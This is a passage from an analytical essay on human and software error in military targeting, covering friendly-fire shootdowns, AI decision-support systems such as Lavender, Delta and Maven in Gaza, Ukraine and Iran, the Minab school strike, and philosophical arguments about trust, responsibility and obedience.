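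On 2 April 2003 another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classed the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so neither the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles nor the Tornado's faulty IFF explains the mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss both shootdowns together. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that a person confirmed the wrong target in "some" of the incidents, without saying which. The British findings on the Tornado therefore should not be applied to the F/A-18.

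### Black Hawk helicopters, 1994

The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks identified them by eye. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. They destroyed two US Army helicopters carrying allied officers and Kurdish civilians, and all 26 people on board died. The Air Force investigated, and the organisational scholar Scott Snook later re-examined the evidence in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The main events took about eight minutes:

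1. At about 10:22 local time, the lead pilot reported a radar contact to the crew of an AWACS, the radar aircraft that was controlling the zone. A controller answered that he saw nothing there.
2. The fighters queried the contacts by IFF and received no lasting friendly reply. After a second report, the controller confirmed that he had radar returns but did not say whose they were.
3. At about 10:28 the lead pilot flew past the helicopters and called them Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman made his own pass and reported seeing two helicopters.
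4. At about 10:30 each pilot shot down one helicopter.

The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on short wings, which made them look more like Hinds from above and behind. The fighter pilots also believed no allied aircraft had entered the zone before them that morning. The helicopters were sending an IFF code meant for flights outside the zone, and their crews were listening to a different radio frequency from the fighter pilots.

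The wingman told investigators that he had not been able to identify the helicopters as Hinds. He had not said so at the time, and the lead pilot took his reply as confirmation. The wingman was a lieutenant colonel and the lead pilot a captain. Snook suggests that having the senior officer fly as wingman made a correction less likely, since the lead pilot could expect him to speak up if something was wrong, while the wingman left the identification to the lead pilot.

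The AWACS crew had more information than the pilots. One controller had spoken to the helicopters earlier, and their symbols had appeared on the crew's displays before mountains hid them from radar. Snook attributes the crew's silence largely to shared responsibility, because several people could have intervened and each could assume it was someone else's job. He also describes a "practical drift", in which army and air force units adapted the rules to suit their daily work until their practices were no longer compatible.

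### How the errors survived

| | Vincennes | Tornado | Black Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false identification | A supervisor matched an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft | Software classed an aircraft as a missile | A pilot mistook one helicopter for another |
| What could have exposed it | The rising altitude on the consoles | A working IFF or better information about nearby aircraft | The wingman's uncertainty and the AWACS crew's information |
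| Why it did not | One man misreported it and another did not check | The operators did not have it | The people who had it did not speak up |
| Time available | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | About a minute | About eight minutes from the first report |

On the Vincennes, checking the altitude again would have exposed the false report. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed another source, because looking at the same symbol again would have given them no new information. In the Black Hawk case, the wingman could have helped just by saying that he could not identify the helicopters.

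Time pressure does not explain all three cases equally well. The Patriot operators believed a missile was about to hit them. The helicopters posed no immediate danger to the F-15s, so the pilots could have flown past again or asked the AWACS crew directly whether any friendly helicopters were in the area.

If the software at the checkpoint labels a man "armed" and a comrade stays silent, the comrade might agree, might not have seen the man, or might assume somebody else will object. The gunner should count that silence as confirmation only if the comrade could see the man and would have voiced any disagreement.

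### What accident inquiries can prove

A good inquiry can prove that a particular kind of failure is possible. The Vincennes tapes, for example, show that a crew can report a descent while its own equipment records a climb. The tapes also showed that the first official account was wrong. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports both Crowe's early description of an aircraft diving outside its air corridor and Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor. More than nine hours after the shootdown, reports from the ship still described a descent.

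Inquiries are less reliable on what would have happened otherwise. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive. Crowe thought it probably had not been, because the aircraft was still closing in and unidentified. Fogarty believed Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. All three had the same tapes, which could not show what Rogers would have decided if he had known the aircraft was climbing.

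Investigators also have interests of their own and know the outcome. Fogarty was on Central Command's staff, and the task force that approved the shot belonged to the same command. Missed clues stand out to someone who knows the aircraft was harmless, but the crew had to pick them out from many others. Both are reasons to treat judgements about blame more cautiously than recorded altitudes.

Three disasters cannot show whether people or machines err more often, because nobody counted the successes on the same basis. Suppose inquiries find that human misidentification caused three wrongful shootdowns and software caused one. If people had identified 3 million aircraft and the software only 100,000, the software would have caused ten times as many shootdowns per identification. If the two totals were reversed, the same four shootdowns would mean that people had caused 90 times as many per identification.

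The list also leaves out errors that somebody caught. There may be no inquiry if a Patriot operator rejects a false missile symbol and the aircraft lands safely, or if a wingman corrects his leader. Studying only wrongful shootdowns also leaves out failures to fire at a real attacker. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire at it. Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision.

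### Written rules and learned classifications

Engineers wrote the rules that Aegis and Patriot used in these cases. One rule active on the Vincennes labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655, at about 380 knots and below 14,000 feet, was far too slow and too low to meet it. Investigators can read such a rule and say exactly why an object did or did not qualify, which is how the British board could criticise the Patriot's criteria as too broad.

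A machine-learning system distinguishes aircraft from missiles using a large number of learned values. After an accident, investigators could run the recorded radar data through the system again, varying the speed or angle to see when the classification changed. They might find the pattern behind the error but no rule that they could read. The effects of a correction would also be harder to predict. Retraining the system on more Tornados might change how it classifies other aircraft, whereas engineers who narrow a written speed limit can work out which objects the change affects.

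The difference would matter less to operators with a minute to decide. The Patriot crew saw a symbol and had no time to examine the criteria behind it, though engineers had written them down. A learned system could leave its operators in the same position, with a plausible label and no second source. But its errors might follow different patterns, so the 2003 Patriot's false-alarm record would poorly predict the newer system's error rate.

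## AI decision support in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

The crews in those accidents were judging single aircraft that they feared might attack them. In Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, armies have used newer software mostly earlier, in headquarters, to help staff work out what to strike. No inquiry into these wars has published recordings like the Vincennes tapes. Public knowledge comes mainly from officials, manufacturers and unnamed insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate or conceal. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the public information available on Gaza and Ukraine in September 2024, and cautioned that they could not independently verify exactly what each system did or at which stage of a decision.

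### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military confirms that it uses Gospel, software that searches intelligence data and recommends buildings and other structures as targets for an analyst to examine. The best-known account of Lavender, which assesses people, is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

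According to these officers, a check of several hundred names found errors in about 10%, and the army then allowed staff to act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. The officers had worked with the system themselves, but nobody has published a log of review times. The 20 seconds also excludes the work of other staff, who had to locate the person and estimate the harm to bystanders.

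The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. According to Israeli descriptions of the wider procedure, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets, and only a commander can order a strike.

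Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, they attribute what happened to the level of confidence that commanders accepted before the army treated somebody as a target. They say this in a footnote and give no new evidence on timing. Both explanations could be true, since an officer can apply a low threshold in 20 seconds. Abraham's officers also said that the number of names depended on the threshold the army set for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

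An officer who approves a name because he assumes the software must be right shows automation bias. If his commander has knowingly accepted that 1 name in 10 will be wrong, the officer is carrying out a policy, and training him to doubt the software would not change that policy. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret, because it depends on whether, for example, a civil defence worker on Hamas's payroll counts as an operative. Participants in the Israeli strike experiment were wary of software, but this does not show how officers worked through a list of names in the autumn of 2023.

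### Shared battlefield data in Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known systems mainly help units share information. Delta is an online map where units and headquarters post and look up enemy positions reported by drones, satellites and observers. Artillery crews use Kropyva on tablets to read maps and calculate how to aim. GisArta passes a reported target to a gun that can reach it. Kahn and colleagues describe all three as tools that combine and query sensor data and provide algorithmic recommendations.

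Algorithmic recommendations do not always involve machine learning. Software can work out how to aim a howitzer or find the nearest free gun using only physics and written rules, and a trained crew can check the answer. Machine learning is more useful for interpreting images. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, a tool called Avengers picks out military vehicles in drone video that units stream through Delta. However, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a lack of detections is weak evidence that a tree line is empty.

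Ukraine also uses software from the American company Palantir. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a tool that combines commercial satellite data, heat sensors and drone footage, and lets users request a view of a particular place at a particular time. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, has claimed that the company's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". He has an interest in saying so, and the phrase could cover anything from supplying a map to choosing the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, claimed more modestly that such systems compiled data about Russian troops, which then informed decisions.

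Some software at the front does more than advise. An essay in The Jerusalem Post distinguishes AI that helps headquarters understand a battle from AI that lets a drone track and approach a target after losing contact with its operator. An operator who uses the second kind has delegated the last part of the attack.

Delta's main functions are clear, since the ministry describes them openly. There appear to be no public figures on how long staff check a position before somebody fires at it, or how often the position is wrong. A shared map makes it easy to count one sighting twice if two units post what they saw in the same drone video.

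### Maven in the war against Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could search drone video that analysts had been reviewing manually. It led to the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which displays information from more than 150 sources in one interface. In the version that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark no-strike areas. An American official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people double-checked its recommendations.

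The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets at over 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. He would not name the tools. Unnamed people familiar with the operations told Manson that the tools included Maven, and that Maven was running Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. They did not connect either with a particular strike.

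Officials have given several figures for the time saved, each for a different task:

- Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in a video on 11 March that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, as DefenseScoop reported. He did not say which processes.
- People involved in a Pentagon inquiry said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes.
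- Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that AI cut the time needed to get top-secret intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

None of these figures shows how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Cooper has insisted that people make the final decisions, and he repeated in April that humans are "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. That assurance does not establish how long the responsible officer looked at each target or what evidence he saw.

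Conley's example is the most favourable to AI, because faster warnings about Iranian air defences can give a pilot more time to react. He said that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", but Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026) gives no data to support this. It reports that Iran had destroyed about 24 Reaper drones, but it is unknown how many more would have been lost without the tool. Friendly fire over Kuwait also brought down three American F-15s. The article does not say what caused the friendly fire, so these losses are not evidence for or against any software.

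### Twenty people against two thousand

An earlier claim about Maven still shapes expectations of it. Kahn and colleagues write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed comparably to the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares the corps's performance in exercises with the cell's performance in a real war.

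The comparison concerns how many people are needed to process targets at a similar pace. It does not show that the 20 identified targets or foresaw harm to civilians as accurately as the 2,000. In an exercise, the organisers can also limit how much the opponent hides or jams. The larger figure includes support staff, whereas the smaller one presumably excludes the people who collect the imagery, label training data and keep the software running.

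Kahn and colleagues also say that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. The reduction in staff from 2,000 to 20 is the same factor, so the figure for time may be a misreported figure for staff. The result is good evidence that software can do much of the clerical work of targeting, but it doesn't justify removing the people whose job is to question the target list.

### The school in Minab

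On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on unnamed officials who took part in a Pentagon inquiry, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

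| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Walls and separate entrances had divided the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017 | Commercial satellite images, which outsiders can check |
| An analyst noticed changes by 2019, but noted them in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| Maven received the site with its old military classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
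| Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | Unnamed officials; the reason for the expectation is unclear |
| Maven's software malfunctioned | No public evidence; Palantir says there is none |
| No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |

The false classification was years old and would also have misled a staff working on paper. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. Former officials quoted by Livingstone blamed people and outdated data.

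More specifically, the officials allege that staff relied too heavily on Maven. If staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current, they made an error of omission. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, so staff may have relied on Maven for a check it was never meant to perform. The 150 sources feeding Maven may also have made what was perhaps a single old entry seem better supported than it was. Someone familiar with the matter says that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that this function has already caught some anomalies.

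Human review had also shrunk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The Biden administration had built up those teams after an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. That strike shows that such errors do not depend on Maven. It is unclear whether a specialist would have caught the mistake in Minab, but images of a football pitch and painted play markings would have given a specialist reason to question the target.

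In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Responsibility for the strike is a separate question from what the software did. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, but does not connect that strike with AI.

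The Pentagon has still not released its own findings on the school strike. Its inquiry began in March, and lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). On 22 November there was still no official explanation of the strike's cause, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian site's summary of reporting in The Atlantic. Until the findings appear, the evidence can neither rule out that AI contributed to the strike nor show that the school would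 have been spared without it.

### More targets for the same reviewers

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a hearing in Washington where critics feared that targeting could become too fast for humans to check. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose ten officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing recommended targets, 10% of which are wrong, and approve every sound one. If they spend an hour on each recommendation, they review 100 a day and catch nine of the ten wrong ones, so one of the 91 targets they approve is wrong. If they spend six minutes on each, they review 1,000 a day and catch half of the 100 wrong ones, so 50 of the 950 targets they approve are wrong.

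| | 100 recommendations a day | 1,000 recommendations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong ones caught | 9 | 50 |
| Wrong ones approved | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong share of approved targets | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The software is equally accurate on the quiet day and the busy day. The officers may not trust it more on the busy day, but they rely on it more because they have less time to find its mistakes. As a result, ten times as many recommendations lead to 50 times as many wrongful approvals.

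At the reported 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the 37,000 names reportedly listed in Gaza in about 206 hours. At an hour a name, 100 officers working eight hours a day would need 46 days. Whether or not the 20 seconds is accurate, an army that wants to use such a list within days has to hire many more reviewers, check only some of the names or accept very short checks. In Iran, the number of targets rose while the number of civilian-harm specialists fell. If Centcom's one remaining specialist had worked through 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, they would have had 86 seconds for each.

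Faster software can also improve a review by gathering the photographs, dates and intercepted calls that an officer used to look up. Six minutes may then be enough to find what once took an hour, provided the evidence on the screen is complete and current. A commander can also limit the number of targets listed each day, or reserve long checks for targets that are near homes or based on old records. Armies could test whether this works by adding known errors to the list and counting how many of them reviewers catch at different speeds. No results of such tests from these wars appear to be public.

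### Restraint when every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, have raised the problem that, even with perfect review, software that produces targets much faster can move practice towards the maximum that the law allows. The law of armed conflict permits some attacks but does not oblige anyone to strike every lawful target. Armies have usually left many alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find or reach them all. Faster target production removes part of that last limit.

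Civilian deaths can mount even when every target is correctly identified. Suppose each strike hits a genuine target and is expected to kill one civilian, and a commander correctly judges each of those deaths proportionate to the military gain. A hundred such strikes would kill about 100 civilians, and 10,000 would kill about 10,000. The commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time, so never has to decide whether the total is justified. More accurate software could even raise the total by removing one reason to reject a recommendation.

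Governments arguably decide how much to destroy, and software only helps them do it. Large bombing campaigns took place long before AI. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault on Iran, which left less time to check targets. Israel says it already had Gospel during its 11-day campaign in Gaza in 2021, which was far less destructive than the war that began in 2023. The software had presumably improved in between, but such a large difference is probably due more to the aims of the two campaigns and the rules that commanders set.

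This weakens the claim that decision-support systems cause destruction on such a scale, but does not refute Shereshevsky and Shany. Leaders' orders depend partly on what their staffs tell them is possible. Cooper described the attack on Iran as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, and an administration whose officers could prepare only half as many targets might have ordered a smaller attack. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the ability to produce targets quickly can influence which policy leaders choose as well as help them carry it out.

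Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without such systems would have destroyed much less. Researchers could study this by looking for periods when an army produced more targets while its orders and rules stayed the same. If strikes also rose, the greater capacity to produce targets would explain part of the increase. Outsiders would need internal records to do this.

One remedy he and Shany consider is a stricter test of proportionality for strikes that software helped to select. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow harm to civilians only when the target was of high value. The second rule would require a definition of high value, which commanders would be tempted to stretch. A fixed threshold could encourage the defending side to place its fighters among more civilians, endangering the people the rule was meant to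 protect.

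## Responsibility, shared danger and obedience

If a strike kills the wrong people, their relatives can demand an explanation from the officer who ordered it, but not from the software that recommended the target. Many people infer that comrades and commanders deserve a kind of trust that software cannot earn, however accurate it becomes. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will.
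2. Comrades and commanders can feel good will towards a soldier, and they have a duty to look after him.
3. They share his danger, so they have a reason to be careful.
4. They can answer questions about their advice.
5. Other people can blame or punish them for lying or carelessness.
6. None of this is true of software.

If the premises hold, a soldier can trust people in a way that he cannot trust software. To conclude that he should believe the comrade on the roof over the software when the two disagree about a rifle, we must also assume that advisers who deserve trust are right more often, which good will alone does not ensure.

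### Trusting and merely relying

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), and most later philosophers have started from her distinction. People who trust depend on somebody's good will, so they can be let down or even betrayed. Kant's neighbours only relied on his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed but not let down. Similarly, after somebody poisons food in a local shop, customers who have nowhere else to go may keep buying there because they rely on guards to frighten off poisoners, though they no longer trust the people around them. Trust doesn't require friendship, since soldiers who raise a white flag trust even their enemy not to fire.

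The gunner relies on the software much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If the software labels a spade as a rifle, the gunner has reason to be annoyed but not to feel wronged. A comrade who claims to be watching the road but is asleep has let him down.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that betrayal occurs only where a relationship depends on loyalty. It points out that Baier did not claim that every breach of trust is a betrayal, although her *Trust and Antitrust* is often cited for that idea. A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post feels let down, not betrayed. Similarly, a soldier who misjudges a shape at dusk has not betrayed his comrades, but one who slips away from his post probably has. The paper also distinguishes acting in a trusting way from having a trusting attitude. For example, soldiers may surrender while fairly sure that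 the enemy will shoot them, because they have no better option.

Baier describes trust as leaving something one values in another person's care, usually with some discretion about how to look after it. A gunner who asks a comrade to watch the road expects him to use his judgement, for instance by shouting if someone climbs the wall behind them. Software that labels objects in a camera picture has no such discretion. Discretion also has limits, which Baier illustrates with a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple and so acts in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. A comrade asked only to watch would also act in an untrustworthy way if he opened fire.

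The people who make software may have good will, although the software itself has none. An army can rely on a manufacturer's wish to keep its contract, and may also trust the engineers to report a fault that nobody else would find. If they conceal the fault, the engineers rather than the software have let the gunner down.

### What danger, loyalty and blame add

The comrade on the roof will probably suffer too if an attacker gets through, which gives him a motive to stay awake and look hard but does not improve his eyesight. Fear may also change what he reports, because he has good reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed attacker. Suppose that fear raises his detection rate from 80% to 90% and his false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. He misses fewer attackers, but if 10% of figures are hostile, the probability that a figure he reports is hostile falls from 47% to 25%. Sharing the gunner's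 danger aligns his interests with the gunner's, but not with those of the villager at the barrier, who is endangered by false alarms.

Loyalty can distort what comrades report afterwards. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the case of Alexander Blackman, a British marine sergeant who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011. He told his teammates that he had just broken the Geneva Convention and that "this doesn't go anywhere, fellas". He was relying on their good will, which is what Baier means by trust. She warns that conspiracy thrives on trust as much as fellowship does. In 2020, an Australian inquiry led by Justice Paul Brereton found credible evidence that 25 personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. Brereton emphasised that the vast majority of the special forces soldiers who served there had behaved honourably.

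Commanders often share none of the danger. An officer who approves a strike from a headquarters in another country faces no physical danger if the target is wrong. He may also be calmer and better informed than anyone at the scene. Soldiers seem to want competence from a leader more than shared risk, since competence came first in Sweeney's wartime ranking.

The premise about answering questions is weaker than it used to be. Systems built on large language models can reply to "why this man?", though a fluent reply may not describe how the system reached its result. People cannot always explain their judgements either, as with the fire officer who credited a sixth sense. But a comrade commits himself by answering. If he says he saw the barrel, others can later check whether he could have seen it from where he stood, and hold him to what he said.

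Being answerable appears to make people more careful. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results followed fewer wrong prompts, missed fewer events that the automation had failed to report, and performed better overall. The simulations tested users of advice, but it is reasonable to expect a similar effect on human advisers. Software does not respond to the threat of blame, but its makers and the officers who field it might, provided that a contract or regulation specifies what each of them must check.

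Good will therefore matters most when the danger is that an adviser will lie, stop watching or run away.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills a civilian. Its developers could not predict the error, because the system learned its own rules from data, and the officer who activated it could not predict or prevent the error either. Blaming people for what they could not foresee or control is unfair, and blaming a machine is pointless, so nobody is responsible for a grave wrong.

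The responsibility gap is narrower for decision support because a person still chooses to act, but that person's approval does not close it. According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), philosophers usually hold people morally responsible only if they helped cause the outcome and understood enough about the situation. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has helped cause the outcome but may not have understood enough. Pilots who supervise armed drones may likewise have to accept a drone's targets if they have no time to check them. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, calls this kind of trust forced and therefore false.

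One reply is that commanders can be responsible for errors without foreseeing each one. A commander who knows that a third of the software's alarms are false can foresee that firing on every alarm will kill villagers, although not which ones. He is responsible for accepting that risk, as he would be for posting an untrained sentry. This argument works well where somebody has measured the error rate or should have, but less well for failures that proper testing could not have revealed.

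Human organisations also leave gaps in responsibility. In the Black Hawk shootdown, several people each failed in a limited way, and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for all 26 deaths. This weakens the claim that software creates a wholly new problem, but adding a second gap would still be bad.

Governments can also name a responsible person in advance. Enemark quotes British policy, which aims to prevent a gap between human commanders and systems that "take decisions or make recommendations". But the named person may become a scapegoat. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* (2022) uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human takes the blame for an accident although control was spread across a system. Naming an officer is fair only if the officer has the time, information and authority to stop the strike.

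Researchers can study whether people feel less responsible when software advises them, but experiments cannot settle whether a responsibility gap exists, because that dispute is about when blame is fair.

### Moral buffering

Cummings proposed that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the consequences of their actions and makes them feel less responsible. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe why someone might want this buffer. People who rely on their own judgement and get it wrong may feel guilty, but if they follow the software, they can share the guilt with those who decided to introduce it. A buffer may therefore protect soldiers from lasting psychological harm, but it also gives them a reason to follow bad advice.

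Cummings's case relies partly on the effects of distance. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was beside them, 70% refused, compared with 35% when the victim was out of sight. Cummings also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found that soldiers sometimes refuse to kill at close quarters but almost never from far away. These findings concern distance from the victim and do not compare advice from software with advice from people. Milgram's experimenter was a man, and a gunner with a remote weapon is equally far from the road whether the advice comes from software or from someone on the roof.

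Faas and colleagues tested computer support more directly by having 274 civilians monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Among those with at least two selectable actions, the number of options made no measurable difference to how responsible they felt.

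People with one option had less control and may simply have judged their position correctly, so their response is not a clear case of buffering. More surprisingly, those with more options felt responsible for the final crash even though no option could have prevented it. This suggests that felt responsibility depends on how much choice people seem to have. An officer whose targeting display offered four bad plans might feel responsible for a result he could not have avoided.

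Some people also appear to use AI to ease their conscience. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who did may already have meant to keep more.

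Together, the experiments make it plausible that software can make people feel less responsible, especially when it removes choices. It is still conjecture that an ordinary software recommendation does this to soldiers in combat, or does it more than a comrade's advice would. Researchers could test this by giving soldiers the same recommendation from either a person or software, then comparing how carefully they check it and how responsible they feel for a mistake.

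### Moral deskilling

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that automated warfare could gradually cause moral deskilling among soldiers who no longer practise making ethical decisions. She thinks the risk remains even when a human supervises the system. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that people who have lost the skill would have to rely on the software, including in situations it was not built for.

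The mechanism is plausible, since Cummings cites research in which heavy automation weakened operators' skills and awareness of their surroundings. But a control-room operator practises a task with a known right answer, and only an analogy supports the claim that the ability to weigh a villager's life against a crew's safety decays in the same way. The experiments described so far last a session or, at most, a university course. None measures soldiers' moral judgement before and after years of using decision-support systems.

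The argument also depends on soldiers getting useful practice without the software, but the gunner gets little feedback on his decisions. Technology could even help, for example by letting a crew replay a doubtful decision with a lawyer. Vallor (2014) accepts in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology can improve moral skills as well as erode them, although she thinks market and cultural forces do not currently favour improvement.

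Organisations can lose moral skill even if every individual keeps it. When Centcom lost most of its civilian-harm team, it also lost much of its capacity to question targets. That loss did not require any officer's conscience to weaken, and better ethics lessons for gunners would not reverse it. Moral deskilling of individual soldiers is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet demonstrated that it happens.

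### Orders and advice

An adviser's report gives the gunner a reason to believe something, so he may ignore a comrade's advice if he doubts it. But an order gives him a reason to act even if he is not convinced. He must normally carry out a lawful order that he thinks foolish, because an army could not function if soldiers obeyed only the orders they agreed with.

A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality would be obvious to any ordinary soldier, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, obedience can excuse a war crime only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

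Suppose a company commander orders the checkpoint crew to shoot anyone whom the software labels "armed". With the error rates used earlier, a third of those people would be villagers. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined, also requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. An order to fire on the label alone, when the crew could look at the person or ask whoever is on the roof, would almost certainly break these rules.

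If the gunner's officers say that the system is "95% accurate", an order to follow every label may sound reasonable, and he does not know the base rate that makes it reckless. The order is then not manifestly illegal to him. Much of the responsibility falls on the commander, who should have found out how often the labels are wrong. By giving the order, the commander has also delegated the decision to the software, although a soldier still pulls the trigger.

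The gunner must not shoot if he can see that the labelled man is a civilian holding a spade or has raised his hands to surrender, regardless of the label or the order. If the picture is too dim to tell, he should report his doubt, ask for another look and hold fire unless the figure attacks.

An order to hold fire unless the software raises an alarm is easier to defend, because it adds a safeguard for villagers. But the software misses 100 of every 1,000 attackers, so the order should leave the crew free to respond to an attack they can see.

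Orders from people may weaken the sense of responsibility too. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) let participants give another person painful electric shocks for money, sometimes by free choice and sometimes on orders. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they act voluntarily, so the researchers interpreted longer estimates as a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that an act is one's own doing.

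Orders weakened the sense of agency among 39 civilian students but had no measurable effect among 38 junior cadets, whose sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. In a second study, 30 senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency than 27 privates when free to choose, but not when following orders. Officer training may therefore strengthen the sense of agency without preserving it under orders. Even under orders, the senior cadets had a stronger brain response to the tone than the privates, which could mean that they registered the consequences more fully. The study compared different people at one time, so it cannot prove that training caused either difference.

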